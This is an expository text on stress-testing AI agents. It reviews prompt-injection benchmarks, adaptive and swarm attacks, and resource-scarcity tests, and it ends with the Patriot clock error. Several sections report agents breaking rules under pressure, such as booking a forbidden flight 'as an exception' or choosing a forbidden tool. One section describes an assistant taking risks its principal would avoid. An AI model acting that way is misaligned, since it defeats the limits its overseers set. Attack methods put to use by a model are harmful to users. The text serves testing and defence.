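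The oracle is a language model that reads the full record of the run. It counts a run as a failure only if the agent's actions caused the targeted risk, because an agent can write that it refuses a request and still carry it out. A person labelled 200 runs as failures or non-failures without seeing the oracle's verdicts, and disagreed with the oracle on seven.

The finished suite has 742 normal tasks and 1,512 attacks. Ma and colleagues ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with 11 different language models, and repeated each attack three times. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded:

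| Successful runs out of three | Chatbot operators | Agent operators |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| At least two | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| All three | 8.9% | 21.8% |

Fewer than half of the agent attacks that worked at least once worked every time. Judging from the study's figures, a single run succeeded about 34% of the time on average, so running each case only once would miss many attacks that can succeed. With GPT-5.4, the safest model in the study, 15.2% of the agent attacks worked at least once, compared with 77.7% for Qwen3.5-35B. Most agents completed over 90% of the normal tasks, so broken scenarios don't explain these failures.

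Attacks spread across several turns worked at least once in 51.3% of cases, compared with 40.9% for attacks in one user message and 13.6% for attacks in one tool result. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents give more weight to what users tell them, and they note that OpenClaw adds protective instructions to tool results. The comparison is confounded, though, because different operators tend to produce different attack patterns. For the warehouse, the 13.6% figure may be the most relevant, since supplier emails reach the agent through a tool.

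Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the attacks and also judged the runs. If it tends to overlook a kind of failure, that failure could be missing from both the scenarios and the verdicts.

### The Agent-Testing Agent: starting from the code

The program in *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) starts from the particular system under test instead of a general list of risks. It reads the agent's code without running it and maps its tool calls, memory use and error handling, looking for gaps such as a missing fallback. It also asks the developer about the agent's purpose and searches for papers, datasets and bug reports on similar systems. A language model uses this information to write hypotheses about the agent's weaknesses, for instance that it handles contradictory requirements badly. The developer checks the list before the tests begin, so this stage still involves a person.

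The program then tests each suspected weakness in its own series of conversations. It plays a user with a goal and a manner, such as impatience, and a judge model scores the agent's performance s from 1 to 10. The difficulty d, also from 1 to 10, starts at 5.5. After each conversation, the program calculates

q = d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5) / 2) − 1)

and keeps q between 1 and 10. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so one conversation can move the difficulty by at most 3 points. The next difficulty is the weighted average of q over all conversations so far. Each has the weight e^(−|s − 5.5| / 3), which is largest for middling scores, because an easy pass or a total failure says little about where the agent's limit lies.

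For example, an agent that scores 8 at difficulty 5.5 gets a conversation at difficulty 7.2 next. If it scores 3 there, q is 5.5 for that conversation. The two scores are equally far from the middle, so the weights are equal and the third conversation has a difficulty of about 6.3.

Komoravolu and Mrini used a program to test two agents, one that plans trips and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Ten professional annotators tested the same agents with the same scoring guides. The program finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days, including scheduling.

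The program's results differed from the annotators' criticisms. Five annotators criticised the travel planner's tone and three criticised the article writer's, but the program didn't report tone as a weakness in either. Six annotators complained about the structure of the articles, which the program scored at 7.6 out of 10. The program scored the article writer at only 3.5 for handling contradictory requirements, a weakness no annotator had mentioned.

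Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that their program finds more diverse and severe failures than the annotators do, but the travel planner's results offer little support for this. The program tried more kinds of test there, covering five categories that no annotator raised, but the agent mostly passed them, scoring at least 8.2 in four of the five.

Komoravolu and Mrini also ran a version without the code analysis and web search. It found fewer weaknesses, and its scores varied more. On weaknesses that the annotators had also raised, the variance was 7.15, compared with 3.23 for the full version. More variance isn't necessarily an error, since an agent can be good at some things and bad at others. The scores for the articles' use of citations are better evidence. The annotators' average was 3.53, the full version's was 3.60 and the reduced version's was 2.24. Reading the code and the literature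 therefore seems to help, though two agents are a small sample. Komoravolu and Mrini also acknowledge that the program can easily miss rare failures, since it runs three conversations per weakness.

### Stress that rises with the agent's success

A generator can also change conditions during a run. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built an engine that makes the environment harder as the agent succeeds. Their agents download pages of simulated trade records, remove duplicates and submit the result.

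The engine has three parts. A schedule turns the agent's number of successes into an intensity i between 0 and 1. A policy sets the chance of a fault at base + scale × i and the chance of corrupted data at scale × i, where base and scale are constants. An adapter turns faults and corrupted data into events that suit the environment, such as a refused request or a duplicated row. The warehouse would need only a new adapter, where a fault might be a rejected carrier booking. A fault cancels a success, so a stuck agent doesn't face rising stress merely because time passes.

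To make runs repeatable, the engine creates a new random number generator at every step, seeded from the run's seed and the step number. The random draw at step 10 is then the same in every run with the same run seed, whatever happened before. Two agents can still face different faults, because if the draw is 0.4, an agent whose successes have raised its chance of a fault to 0.5 gets one, and an agent at 0.3 doesn't.

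Zhang and colleagues used the engine to test whether rising stress harms agents more than constant stress with the same average. They wrote down this hypothesis before the experiment and ran three models on 20 pairs of runs each. In each pair, the intensity rose from 0 to 1 in one run and stayed at 0.6 in the other. The agents retrieved the same average share of the correct records under both conditions. But retrying had no penalty in this version, and no agent chose to skip a page in any of the 120 runs, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference in behaviour.

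A second version, closer to the original plan, did show a small effect for GPT-5, but only under the benchmark's own scorer, which grades a submission's format rather than its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared the same submissions with the correct records.

In a third version, agents had eight requests for five pages, and in the rising-stress arm they lost three of those requests partway through. They then retrieved 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points fewer records than under constant stress, but a simple rule that always retried, without a language model, retrieved 9.6 points fewer. With no spare requests, each fault meant a missed page whatever the agent decided. The engine produces repeatable stress, but these experiments don't show that rising stress reveals more about an agent than constant stress.

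### Fixed suites and adaptive attackers

Once ASEval has produced its 1,512 attacks, anyone can run the same ones on a new agent. *AgentSecBench* (2026) argues for such fixed suites because comparing the results of two defences is meaningless if one faces a stronger attack than the other. A fixed suite is also useful for regression testing, in which a company reruns old tests after every update.

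The drawback is that developers learn to defend against known attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for new ones. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates two meanings of "adaptive". Some attackers know which defence they face, and others revise their attack after seeing how the target responds. The attackers discussed here are the second kind.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks. Several defences that let few fixed attacks through failed against up to 50% of adaptive ones. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the results for fixed attacks come from 420 cases, while those for adaptive attacks come from 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.

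Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, show how much an adaptive score depends on the attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 copies of an attacking model worked together, sharing notes and making up to 20 attempts each. They tried to make the target call a tool that had nothing to do with its task. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed:

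| Target | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |

A tester with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon resists everything. Results also depend on what the attacker has already learned. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could save each successful strategy for later scenarios. An adaptive score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the attacker, the number of attempts and anything carried over from earlier scenarios.

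These percentages do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model, most of the tool calls they tried to trigger were harmless, and few real attackers could make 320 attempts unnoticed.

A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test several defences with a program that learns from its successful attacks. In most cases the program had no successes to learn from, so nothing guided its search. The paper rightly does not treat these failures as evidence that the defences work.

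Adaptive attacks are also hard to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers keep their attack programs private for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run them on the next model. The warehouse company could use both approaches, letting an adaptive attacker look for new failures and adding each successful attack to a fixed suite for testing later versions of its agent. Passing that suite would show that the old attacks no longer work, but reworded versions might.

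### What a generator misses

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a language model repeats the same patterns and can't test for scenarios it doesn't generate. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared maths problems and essay feedback written by models with those written by people. The models' texts were 78% more alike in wording and 51% more alike in meaning. Asking for variety mostly changed surface features. Stress tests have a different purpose, but a generator with the same tendency would produce hundreds of versions of a few scenarios.

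*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes attacking programs that relied on a few kinds of attack. One had seven strategies but took about 80% of its examples from two of them. Another, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Rewarding success alone encourages this narrowing. *AutoPI* also cites a comparison from *ASPIRE* (2026), in which a search that reused what had worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that kept trying new things had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81.

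Damianakis and Psounis also explain why gaps make a system look safer than it is. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which an agent resists the best attacks of class c, let C be all classes and let S be those that the test includes. Then

min over S of R_c ≥ min over C of R_c

because the weakest point among the tested classes can't be lower than the weakest point overall. They give an example in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but resisted an attacker limited to one technique in only 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique as well, but evidently didn't make full use of it.

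One remedy is to use several models as generators. In programming, *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that test cases from one model resemble each other and that pooling several models' cases catches a wider range of errors. The benefit is limited because different models also produce similar outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the main study of this effect, and *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) summarises it as high similarity within and between models. Adding a second model should therefore help less than adding a tester with a really different background. ASEval uses three models for its harmless conversations but only one for its attacks, where variety probably matters more.

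Testers can also alter records of real use, much as ASTAA altered a robot's live messages. The warehouse company could change a few details in last year's supplier emails, keeping their odd formats and half-finished threads. Real records contain things that generated suites lack. Damianakis and Psounis report that people attacking a live defence used deception, disguised text and fake message structure far more often than curated collections of attacks do. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of real attacks are small, so models trained on them learn those particular patterns and stay vulnerable to others. Records also cover only what has already happened, and a new agent has none. The case for this method is plausible, but none of these studies directly compares altered records with fully generated scenarios.

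The third remedy is to make variety part of the generator's goal. In ordinary software testing, *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes a method that steers a model towards inputs with different structures. The method improved branch coverage, the share of the code's decision outcomes that the tests exercised, by 12.89% in one library and 5.14% in another. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders at once, so it could not succeed by exploiting one defender's quirks.

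AutoPI, an attack program that Damianakis and Psounis built, uses a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. It has a model write an attack of every kind for each scenario, then revises those that fail. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, it found at least one working attack for over 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker they tried exceeded 65%. This is the strongest evidence here that a generator can go beyond the kinds of attack it tends to repeat. However, the search and the score use the same list, so omitting a technique from the list would not lower the score. AutoPI also tries one method at a time, whereas the typical attack template in the collections used to build the list combines three techniques.

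## Making resources scarce

A test program can often create a shortage by changing one number, whereas hostile messages are hard to write. For example, it can start the warehouse with $5,000 in cash instead of $50,000, or make every tenth tool call fail. The result is harder to interpret, though, because an agent that runs out of money may have spent badly or may have had too little to do the job at all.

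### What can run short

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, divide an agent's resources into an internal and an external budget. The model's own reasoning uses up the internal budget, which consists mainly of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The agent's actions use up the external budget, such as money, time and storage space. The warehouse company could restrict both:

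| Resource | How to make it scarce |
|---|---|
| Money | Start with little cash, or raise carriers' prices during the run |
| Time | Bring delivery deadlines forward, or slow the tools down |
| Computation | Cap the tokens the agent may use each day |
| Tool calls | Allow 30 calls a day instead of 40 |
| Memory | Limit the size of the agent's notes or the computer's memory |
| Working tools | Make a share of calls fail, or switch off a tool for a week |

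A low limit from the start mainly tests planning, because the agent can account for the shortage on day 1. A limit that shrinks during the run tests whether the agent notices the change and revises its plan. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took away three of their agents' eight requests partway through. Rising prices have a similar but more gradual effect. If shipping prices rise by 2% a week, the money that ships 100 parcels in the first week ships only 57 in week 29.

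Tool failures also use up other resources, since every retry takes time, tokens and another call. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) added brief service errors, incomplete outputs and small formatting faults to the tools of travel-planning agents. The agents then met fewer of their trip requirements, which had not changed. Their ability to follow the user's explicit requests, such as a spending limit, declined more than their ability to keep the plan sensible in general, so a quick look at a plan might not reveal the problem.

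### How low to set the limit

A memory limit that stops one agent may not affect another. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two general-purpose agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 23 prompts. Each fully completed 26% of them, but OpenClaw took about three times as long on average and used about 19 times as much memory at its peak. The comparison covers complete systems, so it can't show which component causes the difference.

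Limits can also be too loose to create any scarcity. *AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) runs each agent in a container, an isolated part of a computer with fixed limits on processors, memory, time and network access. Exceeding a limit ends the run. An agent that finds substitutes for out-of-stock products was allowed 180 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory, but typically used 0.14 seconds and 180 megabytes.

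The study is also too small to support many conclusions about agents, and its method of enforcing limits is more useful than its results. Madiraju and Madiraju repeated each test with only three random seeds, and for three of their five main tasks the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 100%. Their scoring rule is also unclear, because the formula gives half credit to a success that takes twice the allowed time, but they write that it earns none.

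In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) limited each model to 20% or 80% of the average number of tokens or actions it used without a budget. This puts models under similar relative pressure, but a wasteful model gets a larger allowance than an economical one. The method can also produce limits that are too strict to be informative. GPT-5.5's smaller budget for six maths problems came to just 38 tokens per problem if divided equally.

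The warehouse company should probably use both kinds of limit. A limit set as a percentage of normal use helps it compare how well two agents cope with a shortage. An absolute limit, such as the most it is willing to pay per day, lets it check whether it can afford either agent.

### Real scarcity and claimed scarcity

A shortage is real if software enforces it, and only claimed if the agent reads about it but can still use more. In the warehouse, a payment tool that rejects any payment above the cash balance creates a real shortage. An email saying that the cash is nearly gone, when the account holds $50,000, creates a claimed one.

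When models use tools in R³-Bench, the software limits their actions and shows them how many they have left. A model that runs out can still submit its answers but can't do any more work. Jiang and Tang rely more on telling the model that resources are short. They acknowledge that much of the pressure they apply is text, such as urgent wording, and that nothing of real value is at stake.

A shortage can also be real but unannounced, so the agent learns about it only when a call fails. This tests whether the agent can work out what happened. Running the same scenario with and without an enforced shortage, and with and without a warning, would show whether the shortage or the warning changed the agent's behaviour.

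Claimed shortages are easy to generate, but they can contradict other information. If an email says the cash is gone but the payment tool shows $50,000, the test also measures which source the agent trusts. The company can avoid this by also changing the balance the tool shows.

### Tight tasks and impossible tasks

A tight task leaves the agent at least one permitted way to succeed, while an impossible task leaves none. Suppose a customer needs goods by Friday, and the only supplier on the approved list that can deliver in time charges $9,500. The task is tight if the agent has $10,000 in cash, and impossible if it has $9,000 and isn't allowed to borrow.

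An agent given an impossible task should give a justified refusal: it explains what prevents it from doing the job, then stops or asks for help. Jiang and Tang count a refusal as a success only if a verifier accepts it and the agent gives a concrete reason. An oracle that counted only completed orders would pass an agent that bought from an unapproved supplier on credit.

The generator therefore has to determine whether each task it produces is possible. A program can show that a task is possible by finding a permitted plan that fits the budget, but finding none proves the task impossible only if the program checked every plan. It is easier to create impossible tasks on purpose, for instance by removing the only affordable supplier. A test needs both possible and impossible tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the impossible ones.

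### When the run ends with the budget

A shortage can change the choices of even a perfectly rational agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, the game also ends when the player's budget reaches zero.

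Let b be the budget before a step and R the reward from that step, which may be negative. The budget afterwards is

b′ = b + max(−b, R)

The agent can't lose more than it has, so a loss of 20 costs it only 10 if it has 10 left. If v(b) is the expected total reward from this step onwards, then

v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) × v_next(b′)

where the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first term encourages gambling, because it caps the agent's losses. The second encourages caution, because the agent earns later rewards only if it survives.

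Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If it runs out, the user leaves. The assistant can give a moderately detailed answer, which has a 90% chance of earning 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. It can also ask the user for more detail, which always earns 1 point.

Suppose that 10 points are left, so a bad answer ends the conversation. Let F be the reward that the assistant expects from later turns if the conversation continues. To keep the example simple, assume that F is the same after either option. For the assistant, the two options are worth

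- answering: 0.9 × (10 + F) + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 + 0.9F
- asking for detail: 1 + F

On the last turn, F is 0, so answering is worth 8 and asking is worth 1. If F is 100, answering is worth 98 and asking is worth 101, so the assistant should ask, even though answering has the higher average reward. Asking becomes the better choice when F rises above 70.

The principal, the person or company the agent works for, may bear the whole loss of 20. Answering is then worth 7 + 0.9F to the principal, so asking becomes the better choice for the principal above F = 60. Between 60 and 70, the assistant answers and takes a risk that its principal would rather avoid. At F = 65, answering is worth 66.5 to the assistant but only 65.5 to the principal, while asking is worth 66 to both.

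The original example also has a third option, an extremely detailed answer, which makes the conflict larger. It earns 10 points with probability 95% and loses 100 with probability 5%, for an average of 4.5. On the last turn, with 10 points left, the assistant can lose only 10, so it values this option at 9. It values the moderate answer at 8, so it picks the extremely detailed one, which is worse for its principal. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change this, since the assistant could still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to reward a safe alternative instead, and that this works only if some option rules out the bad outcome.

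A rational agent with plenty of resources generally chooses the option with the highest average reward. An agent with few resources tends to be cautious when many steps remain and to gamble when few remain.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also had five language models play a small game. Each model started with $1 and could take a certain $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10, and the game ended if its money ran out. With three rounds, flipping the coin first is slightly better, because the player has only $1 to lose. The three models trained to reason step by step flipped the coin when told to think as long as necessary, but took the certain dollar when told to answer fast. With ten rounds, all five models took the certain dollar. The researchers describe this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The theory also assumes a single resource, known probabilities and perfect rationality, none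 of which would hold in the warehouse.

If the agent in the warehouse test is told that the run ends on day 200, it may take risks in the last few days that it wouldn't take in real use. The company can hide the end date or leave those days out of the results. It should also subtract unpaid debts from the agent's final score, or the score will understate the cost of bankruptcy.

### Breaking rules to reach a goal

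Jiang and Tang tested what agents do when they can't reach a goal within the rules. They added strict rules to three existing benchmarks, for travel planning, website tasks and software tools, and created a medical scenario. They wrote requests that conflicted with the rules. In one case, a user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but a rule prohibited flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late.

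At each step, a verifier checked which of the applicable rules the agent had followed. Rule adherence is the share of applicable rules followed at each step, averaged over all steps. Goal success is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal, even by breaking rules, or gave a justified refusal when the task was impossible. "Isolation" in the table is the proposed remedy, which keeps urgent messages and tool problems away from the part of the agent that plans.

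| Agent | Rule adherence, low pressure | Rule adherence, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with isolation | 0.683 | 0.558 | 0.659 | 0.620 |
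| GPT-4o with isolation | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.632 |

Without the remedy, all five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its goal success rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Llama-3-70B's goal success rose slightly, and the other three models' did not rise. Jiang and Tang interpret lower adherence with higher goal success as a deliberate trade of safety for success. But goal success combines runs that broke the rules with correct refusals, so the table can't show which of the two increased.

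The adherence rate is the share of steps in which an agent follows the rules. An agent that follows a rule for 49 steps and books a prohibited flight on the 50th has an adherence rate of 98%. A score of 0.545 does not mean that the agent kept to the rules in 54.5% of runs.

The remedy barely helped GPT-4o, whose adherence under high pressure was 0.561 with it and 0.545 without. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more, from 0.468 to 0.558. Telling GPT-4o more prominently to follow the rules, or having it criticise its own plans, gave slightly lower adherence than doing neither. These differences are small, and the results have no error margins.

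In the Tokyo case, the agent tried the trains, found that none would arrive in time and booked a flight "as an exception". It refused the same impossible task when the urgent wording was removed. This suggests that the wording mattered more than the lack of permitted options, although a single case is weak evidence. The case also shows why testers should vary claims and real limits separately.

Jiang and Tang also argue that better reasoning helps models justify breaking rules. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly each agent's written reasoning justified breaking rules, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's runs scored 4.6, the highest of the five models, and those of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 1.6. However, GPT-4o still followed more rules under high pressure than any other model, and its adherence fell less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The argument is plausible but not well established, because the study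 tested only five models and used one of them as the judge. All five are also several generations old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

### When the permitted tool never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test in which the permitted way of doing a task always fails. An agent has a permitted tool, a forbidden tool that achieves the same result, and tools for collecting information. Its instructions explain what harm the forbidden tool would cause. Every correct call to the permitted tool returns an error, with a note that the agent did nothing wrong. The forbidden tool works, but only in simulation, so it does no actual harm.

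A language model generates each scenario in five stages. People first choose a field, a workplace, a role for the agent and a dangerous capability. The model then writes

1. the starting situation and the outcomes of using the permitted and the forbidden tool
2. the tools and the information they need
3. the agent's duties and the warning about the forbidden tool
4. the first message with the task
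5. the messages that put the agent under pressure

After each stage, ordinary code checks the structure and a language model checks whether the content is realistic and consistent. If either check fails, the generator repeats the stage.

The generator also checks solvability. It treats each piece of information as a point in a network and each information tool as a link from what the tool needs to what it provides. In the warehouse, for example, one tool might turn an order number into an address, which the carrier-booking tool needs. The check starts from what the agent knows and follows the links until it has everything the permitted tool requires. If any of that information can't be reached, the scenario is invalid. Passing the check proves only that the agent can call the permitted tool correctly. The task still can't be completed by permitted means, because the tool then fails by design.

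The 979 scenarios cover computer security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gains resources without permission. Each scenario comes with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks:

- lack of time
- financial gains or losses
- lack of resources
- a chance to gain power or autonomy
- a threat to the agent itself
- hints about whether anyone is watching or testing it

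For each kind of pressure, the generator writes twelve messages of increasing intensity, some from more and more senior people. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has gone through all the pressure levels.

The score measures how often a model chooses the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the forbidden tool had a name that sounded harmful and 59.3% when it had a harmless name, although the tool's function and the warning about its consequences were the same. A test in which every forbidden tool has an alarming name can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

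These scores do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, where tools usually work at least some of the time. The series of messages also gives a model many chances to use the forbidden tool. A model with a 12% chance of using it after each of the twelve messages would do so in about 78% of its runs. The scores are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, or for learning which kind of pressure affects a particular model most.

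Experts also reviewed, revised and filtered the scenarios, so the test was not fully unattended. The warehouse company could generate similar scenarios without reviewers, but it should add versions in which the permitted tool recovers after several failures. Those versions would show whether the agent will wait, which the original design can't reward.

### Forecasting and dividing a budget

An agent can handle a shortage better if it notices early that its resources won't last. Lin and colleagues tested whether models can notice this. They first let agents work without a limit and recorded what they used. Then, at every step of each run except the last, they showed the same model the run so far and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible.

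Five models forecast what they would still need in puzzles, web searches, programming tasks and a simulated warehouse. The warehouse runs covered 24 weeks in 12 turns, with limits on spending, time and storage space. Across all four kinds of task, the models underestimated their needs more often than they overestimated them. Even the best forecaster in the warehouse, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a range that contained the true figure only about half the time. Task success correlated only weakly with forecasting skill (about 0.35), so the company can't assume that a capable agent will notice a coming shortage.

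The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model rated the task infeasible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that went on to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

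A simple calculation can sometimes replace the model's forecast. If the warehouse has spent $30,000 in 50 days, it will need another $90,000 for the remaining 150 days at the same rate. In the simulated warehouse, such calculations were often as accurate as the models' forecasts of spending, but less accurate than their forecasts of storage space. The company could run the calculation alongside the agent and compare the day the calculation first shows a shortage with the day the agent reacts.

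Lin and colleagues used recordings because asking an agent for forecasts while it worked would use up part of its budget. But the recorded agents never faced a limit, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to a real shortage.

R³-Bench imposes a real limit by giving a model six problems at once and a single budget to divide among them. The problems come from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and each set has three easy problems, two medium and one hard. Wang and colleagues also ran each problem separately with budgets of different sizes, five times per size. They used these runs to calculate how the model could have divided the shared budget to solve the most problems.

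This ideal division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 of six programming problems without tools and with 20% of its normal tokens, while the ideal division would have solved 3.12. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the ideal division uses results that no model could know in advance. With five runs per budget size, it also benefits from some lucky runs.

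A fairer comparison gives each problem an equal share of the budget. When models worked without tools and with 80% of their normal tokens, equal shares did better than the models' own allocations for three or four of the six models (the study gives both numbers). Models also solved fewer of the later problems, although the order was random, so they seem to have spent their budget on whatever came first. The warehouse agent could have the same problem if it used most of its daily tokens on the morning's emails and had few left for an urgent order in the afternoon.

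When models used tools under the strict limit, most of them missed solvable problems mainly because they had used too many resources on others. Under the looser limit, most of them more often gave up partway through. More resources didn't always help. With tools, GLM-5.2 solved an average of 4.48 maths problems at 20% of its normal number of actions but 4.16 at 80%. A test with only one strict and one generous limit could miss failures that occur between them.

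### Nine combinations of budget and tool failure

The warehouse company could combine three budgets with three rates of tool failure. An agent normally makes 8,000 tool calls in 200 simulated days. If a share f of calls fails at random and the agent repeats each failed call until it works, it needs 8,000 / (1 − f) calls on average. That is about 8,900 calls at a failure rate of 10% and 10,000 at 20%. The table shows roughly how many calls would be left over or missing:

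| Budget | No failures | 10% fail | 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 calls | 4,000 left | 3,100 left | 2,000 left |
| 9,000 calls | 1,000 left | 100 left | 1,000 missing |
| 7,000 calls | 1,000 missing | 1,900 missing | 3,000 missing |

The middle row shows why the company should test combinations. A budget of 9,000 calls is enough without failures, and 12,000 calls are enough with a 20% failure rate, but a 9,000-call budget with a 20% failure rate leaves the agent 1,000 calls short. Testing each condition separately, with the other at its easiest level, would miss this shortfall.

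In the four cells with missing calls, the agent can finish only by using fewer calls, for example by checking stock less often or placing larger orders. The company could first write and run a simple program that does this. If the program completes the orders within the budget, the task is tight but possible. If it doesn't, the company needs a better program or some other evidence before it treats refusal as the right answer.

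With 30 runs in each of the nine cells, the test takes 270 runs. For each run, the company should record whether the agent completed its orders, broke a rule or gave a justified refusal. Combining these outcomes into one success rate would cause the same confusion as in Jiang and Tang's results. Using the same 30 lists of customer orders in every cell also helps, because differences between cells then don't come from easier or harder orders.

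If the agent succeeds in half the runs in a cell, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percentage points in either direction. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If the runs in two such cells are independent, their success rates have to differ by about 25 points before the difference is clear. The design can therefore detect a collapse in performance but not a gradual decline. Halving the margin would take 120 runs per cell, or 1,080 in total.

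Random failures are also easier to handle than many real ones, because a second attempt usually works. A carrier's booking service that is down for 20 days has the same failure rate over 200 days as one that fails at random 10% of the time, but retrying won't help during the outage. The company would need separate runs to test long outages.

Even the smaller design uses about 2.2 million tool calls. Runs of 20 simulated days, with budgets a tenth of the size, would cut this to around 220,000. They would still show how the agent copes with an immediate shortage, but not how it copes with one that builds up over months.

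## Running the system for a long time

Some faults don't appear in a short test, however hard its conditions, because they need time to build up.

### Faults that build up

A program with a memory leak reserves memory and doesn't release all of it afterwards. If it loses 2 megabytes an hour and has 1,000 to spare, it runs out after 500 hours, or about three weeks. Counter overflow happens suddenly. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after about 4.29 billion of them, or 49.7 days, and a program that compares the new time with an earlier one can then get a wrong answer. Rounding errors grow when a program repeatedly updates a slightly inexact number.

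AI agents add their own faults. A delivery time in the warehouse agent's notes may be correct in March but wrong by June because the supplier has moved. The agent can also make conflicting commitments that cause no failure until weeks later. If it promises a customer on day 30 that 40 pallets will be available on day 60, then sells the same pallets to someone else on day 45, the first order doesn't fail until day 60.

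### The Patriot clock error

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery at the site had failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's software handled time.

After the radar detected a missile, the software used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the missile would appear next. It then processed radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software converted that count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was slightly too low.

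In 100 hours, the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second. An error of about 0.000000095 seconds in each adds up to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
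| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. Pulses close together have almost the same clock error, so subtracting one time from the other should have removed nearly all of it. Tek Associates explains that the error remained because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. GAO doesn't mention this mismatch.

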